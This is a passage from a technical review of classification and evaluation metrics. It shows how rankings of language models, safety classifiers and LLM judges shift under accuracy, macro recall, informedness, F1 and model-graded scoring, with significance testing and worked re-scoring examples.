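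The paper describes the guesser in one place as always choosing the most common class and in another as sampling labels in proportion to how common each class is. Its score of 56.7 on MRPC fits sampling, since always choosing the most common class would give about 67. Sampling makes the accuracy baseline look weaker than it could be.

WNLI is the only task where the two metrics rank the two systems differently. DistilBERT scores slightly above guessing on accuracy but far below it on informedness. Vickers and colleagues attribute this to the development set, which shares sentences with the training set but gives them the opposite labels, so a model that memorizes its training data does worse than chance. The explanation is plausible, but the printed numbers can't both be right. An informedness of −43.1 means that the recalls on the two classes add up to 0.569. Accuracy is a weighted mean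 of those recalls, so it couldn't reach 56.3% unless nearly every item belonged to one class. On an evenly split set, it would be about 28%, which is also below guessing. The reversal is therefore probably an error in the table. The QQP row has a similar problem, because accuracy and informedness can't both be 77.4 on a test with a normal mix of two classes.

The third experiment used questions about images, where some answers are much more common than others. On the data set GQA, Vickers and colleagues again simulated a model with q = 0.5, this time separately for each type of question. Accuracy and macro F1 were about 0.75 on yes/no types and close to 0.5 on a type with many possible answers, although the simulated skill was the same. Informedness was near 0.5 for every type. For one type with only 46 questions, it was closer to 0.5 on the original data than on a version that GQA's developers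 had resampled to even out the answers. Vickers and colleagues take this as a reason not to rebalance test sets.

They then scored a real model, Reuniter, on KVQA, which requires outside knowledge about the people in a picture. The question types ranked differently by accuracy than by informedness. Questions about intersections, which have two possible answers, ranked fifth of twelve by accuracy (79.5%) but ninth by informedness (56.3%). Across all twelve types, Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.73. This difference could change what a developer works on next, but the experiment included only one model, so it can't show a change in the order of models. In a final test on translation, a system trained to control formality beat an ordinary one on every metric.

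So the case for informedness rests on how its scores can be interpreted. Zero means guessing, and scores from tests with different class mixes are comparable. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes unstable below about 50 items and that some uninformed strategies may still score above or below zero, but they call it the fairest metric for comparing models.

Opitz, writing in the same year, argues that no metric has this status, not even macro recall, which has the same betting interpretation. A bettor who pays one coin per item and wins at fair odds makes a profit only if macro recall is above 1/n for n classes. Opitz recommends reporting accuracy and macro recall together, along with the recall on each class if there are only a few. The disagreement is about whether the class mix of the test set is meaningful. If it matches the mix in use, accuracy gives the share of decisions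 that will be right, which informedness does not show.

### Re-weighting a test to equal class shares

Opitz's prevalence calibration gives each item the weight N/(n × size of its class), where N is the number of items and n the number of classes. On the test with 100 positives and 900 negatives, each positive has a weight of 5 and each negative 0.56. A's accuracy falls from 0.941 to 0.745, which is its macro recall, and B's falls from 0.927 to 0.915.

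Scoring at equal class shares makes sense if the test's class mix is an accident of how the items were collected, if the mix in use is unknown or keeps changing, or if the goal is to compare results from tests with different mixes. It is a poor choice if the real share of positives is known and far from one half. For example, at equal shares, B has a precision of 0.93 and leads A on F1 by 0.91 to 0.66. At 1% positives, A leads on F1 by 0.40 to 0.20, and B raises almost eight false alarms for every positive it finds. A team that chose B for its F1 on the balanced test would therefore get the lower F1 if 1% of its real cases were positive.

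The same arithmetic can re-weight a test to any share. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, define calibrated precision for a test with prevalence p and a reference share p₀:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))

At a 10% positive share, A has 50 true and 9 false positives. A reference share of 1% gives w = 11, so precision is 50/(50 + 11 × 9) = 50/149 = 0.34, as in the first table. Calibrated F1 uses this precision in the usual formula. Siblini and colleagues tested the method on credit card data with 0.17% fraud, and its results closely matched the average over 1,000 random subsamples with the desired share. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) includes calibrated F1 in its work on controlling language models.

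Siblini and colleagues also ranked 30 models on each of 614 classification problems by F1 at its best cut-off, by several measures that combine all cut-offs, and by calibrated versions. Most problems had fairly even classes, and on those the two least similar metrics still had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four problems with under 1% positives, many of the metrics ranked different models first. Four problems are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but the result is in the direction the derivation predicts. On those four, calibrating to a reference share of 50% positives gave a ranking closer to the one from recall and false-positive rates than to the one from ordinary precision. The researchers therefore advise setting the reference share near the real one.

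### Choosing graders and safety classifiers

Class imbalance has become a practical problem in the evaluation of language models, because developers often use one model (a "judge") to decide whether another model's responses break a rule, and violations are usually rare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work mostly at Meta and recommend macro recall, under its other name, for choosing judges. In their main example, two judges label 1,000 responses of which 8.3% are violations:

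| | Sensitive judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall / false-positive rate | 0.76 / 0.15 | 0.57 / 0.08 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Only balanced accuracy ranks the sensitive judge higher. If each judge's rates stayed fixed, F1 would also rank it higher once violations passed about 11% of the data, and accuracy would do so at about 27%. The ranking under both metrics therefore depends on the share of violations in the data the developers collected.

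They argue for balanced accuracy because the judge's purpose is to compare the violation rates of several models. If a model's true rate is x, the rate measured with the judge is recall × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x). The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by informedness, which is recall minus false-positive rate. If one model breaks a rule 5 percentage points more often than another, the measured gap is 3.1 points with the sensitive judge and 2.5 with the cautious one.

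This leaves out sampling noise, which also depends on the judge. A judge that flags more responses produces a noisier estimate. How well a judge separates two models therefore depends on its informedness divided by √(y(1 − y)), where y is the share of responses it flags. At 8.3% violations the two judges differ by about 1% on this measure, so they would separate the models about equally well. In a second example from Collot and colleagues, one judge has a recall of 0.25 and a false-positive rate of 0.025, and the other has a recall of 0.20 and no false positives. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 against 0.60, but with violation rates around 20% it would need about a third more responses to detect the same difference.

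Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models, to test which metric most often selects the judge that ranks the models most accurately. Even with sampling noise, balanced accuracy did best, selecting that judge 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But the simulation drew each judge's recall and false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. Real candidate judges are better and more alike, so the advantage may be smaller for them. Collot and colleagues also assume that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which is false if the judge favors responses from its own family of models.

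Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared their safety classifier, which screens users' conversations, with other open models on ten public benchmark sets, after removing items whose labels conflicted with their safety policy. The best general-purpose reasoning model was slightly ahead on mean F1. Repeating items of the smaller class until both classes were equal was enough to put their own classifier first, though the two systems' scores were close.

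On their internal benchmark, they also fixed the false-positive rate instead of the class mix, letting each model flag at most 5% of safe items. Iris and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had similar F1 on user requests, 88.8% and 88.5%, but under this limit Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek 46.6%. DeepSeek's probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, so a stricter cut-off lost many correct detections. When two systems have the same false-positive rate, the one with higher recall also has higher precision, F1 and accuracy at every prevalence, so the ranking still holds when positives are rare, as long as each system's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

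Model rankings often don't survive a change of metric. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran Polish and multilingual safety classifiers on 3,000 unfiltered user prompts. Their small Bielik Guard model had a precision of 77.7%, against 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard. Górski and colleagues tested the same three models on PolyGuard-PL, where 43.7% of the items are harmful. Bielik Guard came last, with an F1 of 0.475, against 0.816 for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 0.766 for Qwen3Guard.

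Górski and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the share of harmful items, but that can't be the whole cause. On PolyGuard-PL, HerBERT-PL-Guard had both higher recall than Bielik Guard and a lower false-positive rate (7.0% against 19.7%). With those rates, it would be more precise than Bielik Guard at any share of harmful items, so its lower precision on real traffic must come from other differences between the studies. Ordinary user prompts differ from benchmark prompts, and Bielik Guard wrongly flagged only 0.63% of the ordinary ones. Wróbel and colleagues also judged each model by that model's own definition of harm, whereas Górski and colleagues used one set of labels for all models and re-tuned Bielik Guard's cut-offs. Wróbel and colleagues' annotators checked only the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so these systems' recall on real traffic is unknown.

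## Re-scoring studies: the same classifications under several metrics

Two groups of researchers ranked the same Polish safety classifiers in opposite orders, but they also used different prompts, labels and cut-offs, so their disagreement is weak evidence about the choice of metric. Re-scoring removes this problem. Researchers store each system's answer to every item, score those answers with two metrics, and compare the rankings. Because the answers are the same, any difference between the rankings comes from the metric.

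### Tweet sentiment: 37 systems

In 2017, SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, asked teams to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked the teams by macro recall because uneven classes distort it less (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2019, *SemEval-2017 Task 4*). They also reported accuracy and the official measure from earlier years, F1 averaged over the positive and negative classes.

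Opitz took the predictions of 37 teams and re-scored them under more than a dozen metrics. These are the eight best systems by the official measure, with all scores multiplied by 100:

| System | Official rank | Macro recall | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Recall on class 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 68.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 82.9 / 51.2 / 70.2 |
| B | 1 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 87.8 / 51.4 / 65.2 |
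| C | 3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 81.7 / 56.0 / 65.2 |
| D | 4 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 80.3 / 54.2 / 67.6 |
| E | 5 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 69.8 / 64.0 / 66.8 |
| F | 6 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.5 / 58.7 / 65.6 |
| G | 7 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 77.4 / 53.9 / 63.5 |
| H | 8 | 64.5 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 65.3 / 63.6 / 64.5 |

A and B tied for first on macro recall, and E came fifth. On accuracy, E is first of the eight and A drops to fifth. Of the 28 pairs of systems, 8 swap places between the two metrics and one is tied on macro recall, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.39. These eight systems have similar scores, so tau would probably be higher over all 37.

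The class recalls explain why A and E swap places. Accuracy is the mean of the three recalls weighted by class size, so the class sizes can be calculated from the table as about 32%, 48% and 19% of the test tweets. E's recall is 12.8 points higher than A's on class 2, 13.1 points lower on class 1 and 3.4 points lower on class 3. E therefore scores 1.2 points below A on macro recall, which weights the classes equally, but 1.3 points above A on accuracy, where class 2 has almost half the weight. Under macro recall, one class 3 tweet counts as much as about two and a half class 2 tweets.

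Opitz gives no confidence intervals. Chance could account for part of a gap of about one point, but it is less likely to explain a gap of 12.8 points on a class that covers nearly half the test.

Opitz argues for E on the basis that the mix of sentiments on Twitter is uncertain. E's recalls range from 64.0% to 69.8%, and B's from 51.4% to 87.8%. If those recalls hold, each system's accuracy would stay within its range whatever the class mix. But if no class is expected to be more common than another, the expected accuracy is the macro recall, which is higher for B. E is the better choice for someone who wants to limit the worst case.

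Opitz lists 14 summary scores for these systems' predictions. B is first or joint first on ten of them, E on five, and A is joint first on three. However, the organisers listed A first, and when Opitz checked Google Scholar, the paper on A had 555 citations and the paper on B had 271. None of the papers on the other six systems had more than 30. Opitz suggests that the order of the list may have affected the citation counts, although these depend on many other things. Where researchers have no strong argument for one metric, Opitz recommends naming several winners.

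Across all 37 teams, only four pairs of metrics give identical rankings, and all four pairs must agree mathematically. One such pair is macro recall and accuracy re-weighted to equal class sizes. Opitz measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, runs from −1 to 1. The ranking by recall on class 2 agreed least with the others, and its correlation with any of them was at most 0.14. Among the top eight teams, the two official winners do worst on this class, the most common one in the test.

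The teams knew the official measure in advance and could tune their systems for it. A's results look as if some accuracy in the largest class was traded for more correct labels in the smaller ones. Re-scoring therefore shows how these outputs rank under accuracy, but a contest run on accuracy might have produced a different order.

### Five metrics on 253 Japanese answers

The SemEval systems date from 2017, but *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis of language models, on a test whose classes are much more uneven in size. The data set, JF-ICR, contains 253 questions that investors asked Japanese companies, each with the company's answer. The model must place the answer on a five-step scale from −2 (strong refusal) to +2 (strong commitment). This takes some judgment, because a phrase such as "we will consider it positively"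 can be a polite way of promising nothing.

Of the 253 answers, two are strong refusals, 11 are weak refusals, 72 are neutral, 139 are weak commitments (+1) and 29 are strong commitments. A rule that always predicts +1 is therefore right 54.9% of the time.

Chang and colleagues used accuracy, macro F1 and three metrics that are less common:

- Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa in which a larger miss on the scale costs more than a smaller one.
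- Within-one accuracy counts a label as right if it is at most one step from the reference answer.
- Worst-class accuracy is the lowest recall among the five classes.

They tested four models with extended reasoning switched off. The table shows the results for a neutrally worded prompt at temperature 0, which makes a model's output almost deterministic. The counts of correct items are calculated from the accuracies.

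| | Correct items | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 156 | 0.617 | 0.511 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 142 | 0.561 | 0.389 | 0.358 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 140 | 0.553 | 0.372 | 0.339 |
| Always +1 | 139 | 0.549 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 137 | 0.542 | 0.361 | 0.340 |

The models rank in the same order by accuracy and macro F1. Weighted kappa reverses the last two, which differ by 0.001 on that metric. Qwen classifies two fewer items correctly than the rule that ignores the input, but its macro F1 is two and a half times as high because it finds some members of the smaller classes, which have little effect on accuracy.

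The other two metrics change the order more. Chang and colleagues ran every model with five prompts at three temperatures, which gave 15 rankings for each metric. They then combined each metric's rankings using three voting methods. On worst-class accuracy, all three methods put Gemini first, while Claude finished second, third or last depending on the method. On within-one accuracy, Claude again came first, but Gemini came last.

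### Screening out weak metrics

It would be easy to discard the two metrics that give inconvenient rankings after seeing the results. To avoid this, Chang and colleagues fixed a rule before they ranked the models. A metric must pass three tests:

1. Headroom: the majority baseline must leave at least 0.15 of the scale above it.
2. Support: the score must not depend on a class with fewer than 50 items.
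3. Signal: the gap between the best and the worst model must be at least as large as the metric's standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a score.

| Metric | Headroom | Support | Gap / standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.451 | 253 | 2.4 | pass |
| Macro F1 | 0.858 | 253 | 2.9 | pass |
| Weighted kappa | 1.000 | 253 | 2.0 | pass |
| Within-one accuracy | 0.090 | 253 | 2.0 | fail |
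| Worst-class accuracy | 1.000 | 2 | 0.86 | fail |

Within-one accuracy is too easy to be a useful test, because a model that always answers +1 gets credit for every neutral answer and every commitment. Chang and colleagues put this baseline at 0.91, but their own class counts give (72 + 139 + 29)/253 = 0.949, which leaves only 0.051 between the baseline and a perfect score. Across all prompts and temperatures, the models scored from 0.806 to 0.957, so even the best result was only 0.008 above the baseline.

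Worst-class accuracy fails because there are only two strong refusals. Recall on that class can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a single item can decide which model comes first.

The rule is sensible, but it is more lenient than it looks. Macro F1 passes the support test because it averages over all 253 items, yet it gives each class a fifth of the weight, including the strong-refusal class, which has only two items. If one model misses both strong refusals and another finds one with no false alarms, the second model has an F1 of 0.67 on this class, which adds 0.13 to its macro F1. That one item adds more than Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 on this metric (0.12). The 95% interval for Claude's macro F1 runs from 0.354 to 0.639, which is too wide to place the model precisely.

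The signal test is also weak because equally good models would usually pass its threshold of 1. With this test's noise, the gap between the highest and lowest scores of four such models would average about 0.045 in accuracy, or one and a half standard errors, by chance alone.

### Telling a reversal from noise

Claude answered 14 more items correctly than GPT-5.4. To judge whether this reflects a real difference, we need to know how much the result would vary if Chang and colleagues had drawn another 253 questions of the same kind. The usual method is the paired bootstrap:

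1. Draw 253 items at random from the test with replacement, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Score both models on this sample and note the difference.
3. Repeat many times (2,000 here).
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference between the models. The method is "paired" because both models get the same sample each time. Some questions are hard for every model, and a sample with many of them lowers both scores together, so this part of the noise cancels out in the difference. The paired margin is about 6 points either side of the difference between Claude and GPT-5.4, compared with about 8.6 if the two scores were treated as independent.

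| Pair | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude − Qwen | 0.075 | 0.020 to 0.134 | 0.012 |
| Claude − Gemini | 0.063 | 0.008 to 0.123 | 0.040 |
| Claude − GPT | 0.055 | −0.008 to 0.115 | 0.080 |
| GPT − Qwen | 0.020 | −0.043 to 0.087 | 0.55 |
| Gemini − Qwen | 0.012 | −0.051 to 0.075 | 0.71 |
| GPT − Gemini | 0.008 | −0.043 to 0.055 | 0.76 |

The p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. Only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong count toward that difference. The width of the interval for Claude and GPT-5.4 implies about 64 such items, of which Claude got roughly 39 right and GPT-5.4 got 25. A fair coin tossed 64 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

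**The smallest detectable difference.** Before running a comparison, researchers can calculate how large a real difference would have to be for the test to find it reliably, usually 80% of the time. If d is the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right and N is the number of items, then approximately

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(d/N)

With 253 items and the d of 0.20 to 0.30 that Chang and colleagues observed, the formula gives a detectable difference of 8 to 10 percentage points at 80% power. They state 5 to 7 points for the same power, which matches the formula with 1.96 in place of 2.8. That is the size at which an observed difference just becomes significant, and a real difference of that size would pass the test only about half the time. Even the largest gap in the table, 7.5 points, is below the 8 to 10 points needed for 80% power. Detecting the two-item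 gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini, if it is real, would take about 30,000 items.

Four models form six pairs. If all the models were equally good and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 26%. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6 = 0.0083, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The smallest p-value here is 0.012, so none of the six differences in accuracy is significant. Claude is probably the best of the four on this test, since it leads on accuracy, macro F1 and weighted kappa, but the six accuracy comparisons aren't enough to establish that.

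They also compared the models' accuracy under each of the 15 combinations of prompt and temperature, which makes 90 tests. Of these, 41 had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and five remained significant after Holm–Bonferroni correction. Qwen was the less accurate model in all five. Two compared it with Claude under a prompt that asked for the literal meaning, and three compared it with GPT-5.4 under a prompt that asked for the speaker's intention. These five results aren't independent evidence, because they repeat the same items and the same two prompts at different temperatures, but they do suggest that Qwen is weaker under some instructions.

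All these tests assume that the 253 items are independent, which may not be true. The data set's description on Hugging Face, which hosts it, gives its size as 94 examples. Chang and colleagues think this description is out of date, but note that they would have to recompute the intervals if the 253 rows turned out to include variants of a smaller set.

Gemini and Qwen swap places under weighted kappa on these 253 answers, with scores of 0.339 and 0.340. But people use a benchmark to learn how models will do on other questions, and on a new sample either model could come out ahead under any of the metrics. A reversal is worth reporting as a finding if each model leads on one of the two metrics by more than chance would explain, which means the intervals for the difference between them must exclude zero on opposite sides. None of the reversals on JF-ICR comes close to this.

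The gap between two systems can change significantly with the metric even when one of the two gaps is indistinguishable from zero. One system then leads under one metric and the two tie under the other, which is a weaker result than a reversal but easy to mistake for one.

### Metric choice beside other choices

Chang and colleagues estimated how much the ranking depends on the metric, the temperature and the prompt by measuring what share of the six pairs of models swap places, on average, when only one of these changes. With the three metrics that passed the screening, changing the metric swapped 19% of pairs and changing the temperature swapped 12%. Changing the prompt swapped 47%, close to the 50% expected from shuffling the models at random. Including the two metrics that failed the screening raised the figure for metrics to 28%.

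This comparison favors the metric because two metrics applied to the same answers share most of their noise, while a new prompt produces new answers with new noise. The models are so close that chance could account for a good part of the 47%, and Chang and colleagues give no margin of error for any of the three figures.

Afolabi and Lee (2026), in *RankShift*, made a similar comparison on a larger scale for document parsing, which means converting page images into structured text. They tested 16 models on the 1,355 pages of the OmniDocBench benchmark, varying the scoring metric, the pages and the method of matching a model's text to the reference text.

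Their three metrics all measure how similar two texts are. Normalised edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. BLEU measures the share of the model's words and short phrases that also appear in the reference, which makes it a kind of precision. METEOR matches single words and gives more weight to recall. None of them is accuracy or F1, but comparing them is still useful because they count different things.

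| What changes | Kendall's tau between rankings |
|---|---|
| Metric (mean of three pairs) | 0.78 |
| Original pages or scanned copies of them | 0.80 |
| Page layout (mean) | 0.49 |
| Page type, such as newspaper or exam paper (mean) | 0.48 |
| Reference format, matching whole pages | 0.77 |
| Reference format, matching block by block (mean) | 0.33 |

The tau between edit distance and BLEU was 0.70, between edit distance and METEOR 0.77, and between BLEU and METEOR 0.87. With 16 models there are 120 pairs, so 18, 14 and 8 pairs swapped places, respectively. The model dots.ocr ranks first on edit distance, but Youtu-Parsing, fourth on edit distance, ranks first on both BLEU and METEOR. Hunyuan OCR rises from eighth to fifth under BLEU. Afolabi and Lee test whether the reversals between matching methods exceed ordinary variation, but they report no such test for the change of leader between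 metrics.

Afolabi and Lee conclude that metric choice is the most stable of the three dimensions. This is true of the averages for each dimension, although the scanned copies alone produced a slightly higher tau. The intervals are also wide, with the one for edit distance and BLEU running from 0.46 to 0.87. They computed the intervals by resampling the 16 models instead of the pages, so the width reflects how much the result depends on which models they included.

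The low figures for page type and layout partly reflect noise, as with the prompts in JF-ICR. The page-type and layout rankings come from separate sets of pages, one with only 52, whereas the three metrics all score the same pages.

Before computing edit distance, the benchmark's program can split the model's text into blocks and match each block with one in the reference. The reference exists in two formats, which divide the same page differently. A correct block that the program matches with the wrong reference block can score close to zero. Changing the format or the matching doesn't require running the model again, so this too is re-scoring. Under one combination of format and matching, GLM-OCR ranks 2nd and RolmOCR 14th. Under another, they rank 13th and 5th. Both combinations use edit distance, so a paper that names only its metric omits the part of the scoring that matters most here.

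*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) studies relation extraction, the task of listing facts in a document that link two entities, such as a person and a birthplace. Some facts appear in a single sentence, and others require combining several sentences. Researchers often report the difference between a system's F1 on these two groups as a sign of how well it reasons across a text. Lu and colleagues ranked systems by this difference, not by overall F1.

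They stored the predictions and made 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems, each time changing one part of the evaluation. The order of a pair reversed 13 times:

- Ten reversals came from the cut-off that turns a system's scores into predictions.
- Three came from a revised set of reference answers.
- None came from the scoring function.

The main text doesn't give the number of checks, out of 57, that changed the scoring function, so the zero may partly reflect a small number of attempts. The ten cut-off reversals aren't ten separate findings either, because they all compare the same two policies, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and each system's own way of choosing one. The difference is large for some systems, such as a family of models that learns its own cut-off and loses 47 to 61 points of F1 at a fixed 0.5. Changing the cut-off changes which facts a system reports, so it isn't a change of metric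 in this section's sense, even though it uses stored scores.

One of the reversals caused by revising the reference answers may be only a tie. The original labels of the DocRED data set omit many true facts, which human annotators later added. On the original labels, one system leads its rival by 0.031, with a 95% interval from 0.017 to 0.046. On the revised labels, it trails by 0.005, with an interval from 0.019 behind to 0.009 ahead. The change of 0.036 is statistically significant, but the new order isn't. The original labels probably lowered the scores of systems with high recall, because a true fact missing from the labels counted as a false positive when a system predicted it. The revision corrected this by different amounts for different systems.

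Lu and colleagues also give a simple condition under which two systems can't change places:

lead under the first scoring > change in system 1's score + change in system 2's score

The lead can't shrink by more than the sum of the two systems' score changes, each counted as a positive number, so the order holds if the lead is larger than that sum. In the SemEval table, A leads E by 1.2 points on macro recall. Moving to accuracy lowers A's score by 3.0 and E's by 0.5, a total of 3.5, so a reversal was possible. It happened because A's score fell by 2.5 points more than E's. If both scores had fallen by 3.0, the order would have stayed the same. Lu and colleagues found a case of this kind when they changed the rule for deciding which facts count as lying within one sentence. The difference shrank for all eight systems they could test, and no pair reversed.

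The counts in this audit describe copies that Lu and colleagues trained themselves, because the published versions of the systems scored 3.6 to 10 points below the results in the original papers. Lu and colleagues label the counts exploratory, meaning they weren't part of the analysis fixed in advance.

### Finding out which metric to use

Re-scoring can show that A and B win the tweet contest on macro recall and E wins on accuracy, but not which system is better. Both metrics are computed from the same answers and reference labels, so deciding which metric a user should care about takes evidence from outside the comparison.

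For machine translation, metrics can be checked against human ratings. Lu and colleagues compared three metrics with the official human scores for translation systems in a 2019 contest. Besides BLEU, they used chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, and BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a language model assigns to words. For German to English, BLEU's ranking agreed best with the human ranking, with a tau of 0.683 against 0.667 for chrF and 0.650 for BERTScore. For Chinese to English, the order was reversed, with BERTScore at 0.771, chrF at 0.752 and BLEU at 0.733.

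With 15 or 16 systems, one swapped pair changes tau by almost 0.02, so in each language the best metric beat the next by a single pair of systems. The organisers also publish two versions of the human ratings, one raw and one adjusted for how strict each person is. For an average of the three metrics, switching between these versions changed the agreement by 0.050 in German and 0.038 in Chinese, more than the gap between the best and second-best metrics.

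Collot and colleagues simulated the choice of a judge, so they knew the true order of the models and could measure how much ranking accuracy was lost through a poor choice. The average loss was 0.033 when they chose the judge by balanced accuracy, 0.049 by macro F1, 0.067 by accuracy and 0.094 by F1. This favors balanced accuracy for choosing a judge, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many tweets a system will label correctly.

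Nor do the reversal rates carry over from one task to another:

| Task | Systems | Change of metric | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese financial answers | 4 | Accuracy to macro F1 | 0 of 6 |
| Japanese financial answers | 4 | Accuracy to weighted kappa | 1 of 6 |
| Tweet sentiment, top eight | 8 | Macro recall to accuracy | 8 of 28 |
| Document parsing | 16 | Edit distance to BLEU | 18 of 120 |
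| Translation, German to English | 16 | BLEU to chrF | 3 of 120 |
| Translation, German to English | 16 | BLEU to BERTScore | 10 of 120 |
| Question answering | 3 | Exact match to token F1 | 1 of 3 |

The translation and question-answering rows come from further checks by Lu and colleagues. The rows differ for several reasons that these studies can't separate. Some metrics have more in common than others, some rows have more uneven classes, and some groups of systems are much closer together. The tweet systems show a high rate partly because the table includes only the eight best.

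Whether a ranking changes seems to depend a lot on how close the scores are. Lu and colleagues re-scored 45 published systems on TACRED, another relation-extraction test, with the original reference answers and a corrected version. Of the 990 pairs of systems, 88 swapped places, and 40 of these were within half a point of each other. Their statistical procedure, which combines the two versions, classified all 88 pairs as ties. On a task where the leading systems are several points apart, the same correction might not have changed their order.

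A team that wants to know whether its ranking depends on the metric therefore has to re-score its own systems. This takes very little compute if the team has stored the outputs. Lu and colleagues ran 14 such audits, each with 10,000 bootstrap samples, in 47 seconds on one core of a desktop processor.

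## Re-scoring studies: exact match against human and model graders

The systems in the tweet contest picked labels from a fixed list, so a program could compare each label with the reference without error. When a model answers in its own words, exact match often rejects answers that a person would accept. Researchers can measure how often this happens by asking people to grade the same answers. They can also use a model grader, which is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

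Only some of these studies re-score stored answers, which isolates the effect of the metric. In the others, researchers run the models again with a different prompt or test format, so the answers also change and the ranking can shift for reasons other than the metric.

### Why exact match is harsher on some models

DROP is a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic. One question asks how many field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made in a game, and the reference answer is "2". A model that writes "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" is right, but it scores 0 on exact match. It also scores 0 on token F1, because "two" and "2" are different strings. In another test the reference answer is "stroke", and a nine-word sentence that correctly gives a stroke as the cause of death has a token F1 of 0.22. Adding units can also lower a correct answer's score, as when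 a model writes "38 years" and the reference is "38".

To allow for extra words, Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, used a looser rule that accepted any answer containing a reference answer. This still rejects "atomic bomb" when the reference is "nuclear weapon", and it can reward hedging, since "1994 or 1995" contains the right year. Three graduate students graded the stored answers of four models on four question sets. Cohen's kappa between the looser rule and the students' majority verdict ranged from 0.28 to 0.61. For five model graders it ranged from 0.30 to 0.97, with most values above 0.8. The lowest values came from TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are so uneven in number that kappa can be low even when two graders nearly always agree.

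A low score for every model would not change a ranking. The trouble comes from differences between models in how they phrase right answers. If every exact match is a right answer, then

exact match = share of answers that are right × share of right answers that use the reference's wording

Suppose a terse model answers 60% of the items correctly and uses the reference's wording for 80% of those answers. Its exact-match score is 48%. A verbose model that answers 80% of the items correctly but uses the reference's wording for only half of those answers scores 40%, so it ranks lower on exact match.

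### Eight open models on four reading tests

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, in effect measured both factors for eight open models. They took about 1,000 questions from each of four reading tests normally scored by exact match and token F1. Each model answered each question once, and three other models then graded the answers that had failed exact match. Exact matches counted as right automatically, though grading all the answers gave almost the same scores.

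Two of the researchers also graded a sample by hand. They drew 200 questions, dropped those with a wrong reference answer and graded all eight models' answers to the remaining 161, for a total of 1,288 answers. The average correlation with these human grades was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1, where an answer was right if it scored at least 0.5. Lowering that cut-off to 0.3 raised the correlation only to 0.45. The correlations for the three model graders were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, the highest being for Qwen 2.5 72B.

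The figure for exact match is probably too low. None of Llama 3.1 70B's 161 hand-graded answers is an exact match, although the model matches exactly on 34% of the questions in DROP and 61% in Quoref, another of the four tests. A random sample would contain dozens of matches, so the hand-graded sample seems to over-represent questions where exact match fails. It still shows that the graders recognize right answers that exact match misses.

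The rankings come from the full sets of questions and don't depend on this sample. On DROP, all three model graders put the eight models in the same order, which is very different from the order by exact match:

| Model | Exact match, % (rank) | Token F1, % | Qwen grader, % (rank) | Accepted answers that match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 (3) | 50.8 | 83.3 (1) | 41% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.9 (6) | 25.6 | 78.3 (2) | 18% |
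| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6 (1) | 56.0 | 75.3 (3) | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 (2) | 49.2 | 70.0 (4) | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 (8) | 8.8 | 60.6 (5) | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 (4) | 45.1 | 58.8 (6) | 58% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.1 (5) | 27.1 | 48.5 (7) | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6 (7) | 11.3 | 40.9 (8) | 4% |

Gemma 2 27B is first on exact match and third under the graders, and Qwen 2 72B rises from sixth to second. Of the 28 pairs of models, 9 swap places between the two rankings, which gives a Kendall's tau of (19 − 9)/28 = 0.36. Token F1 agrees slightly better with the graders, but it changes the exact-match order of only one pair, and its tau with the Qwen grader is 0.43.

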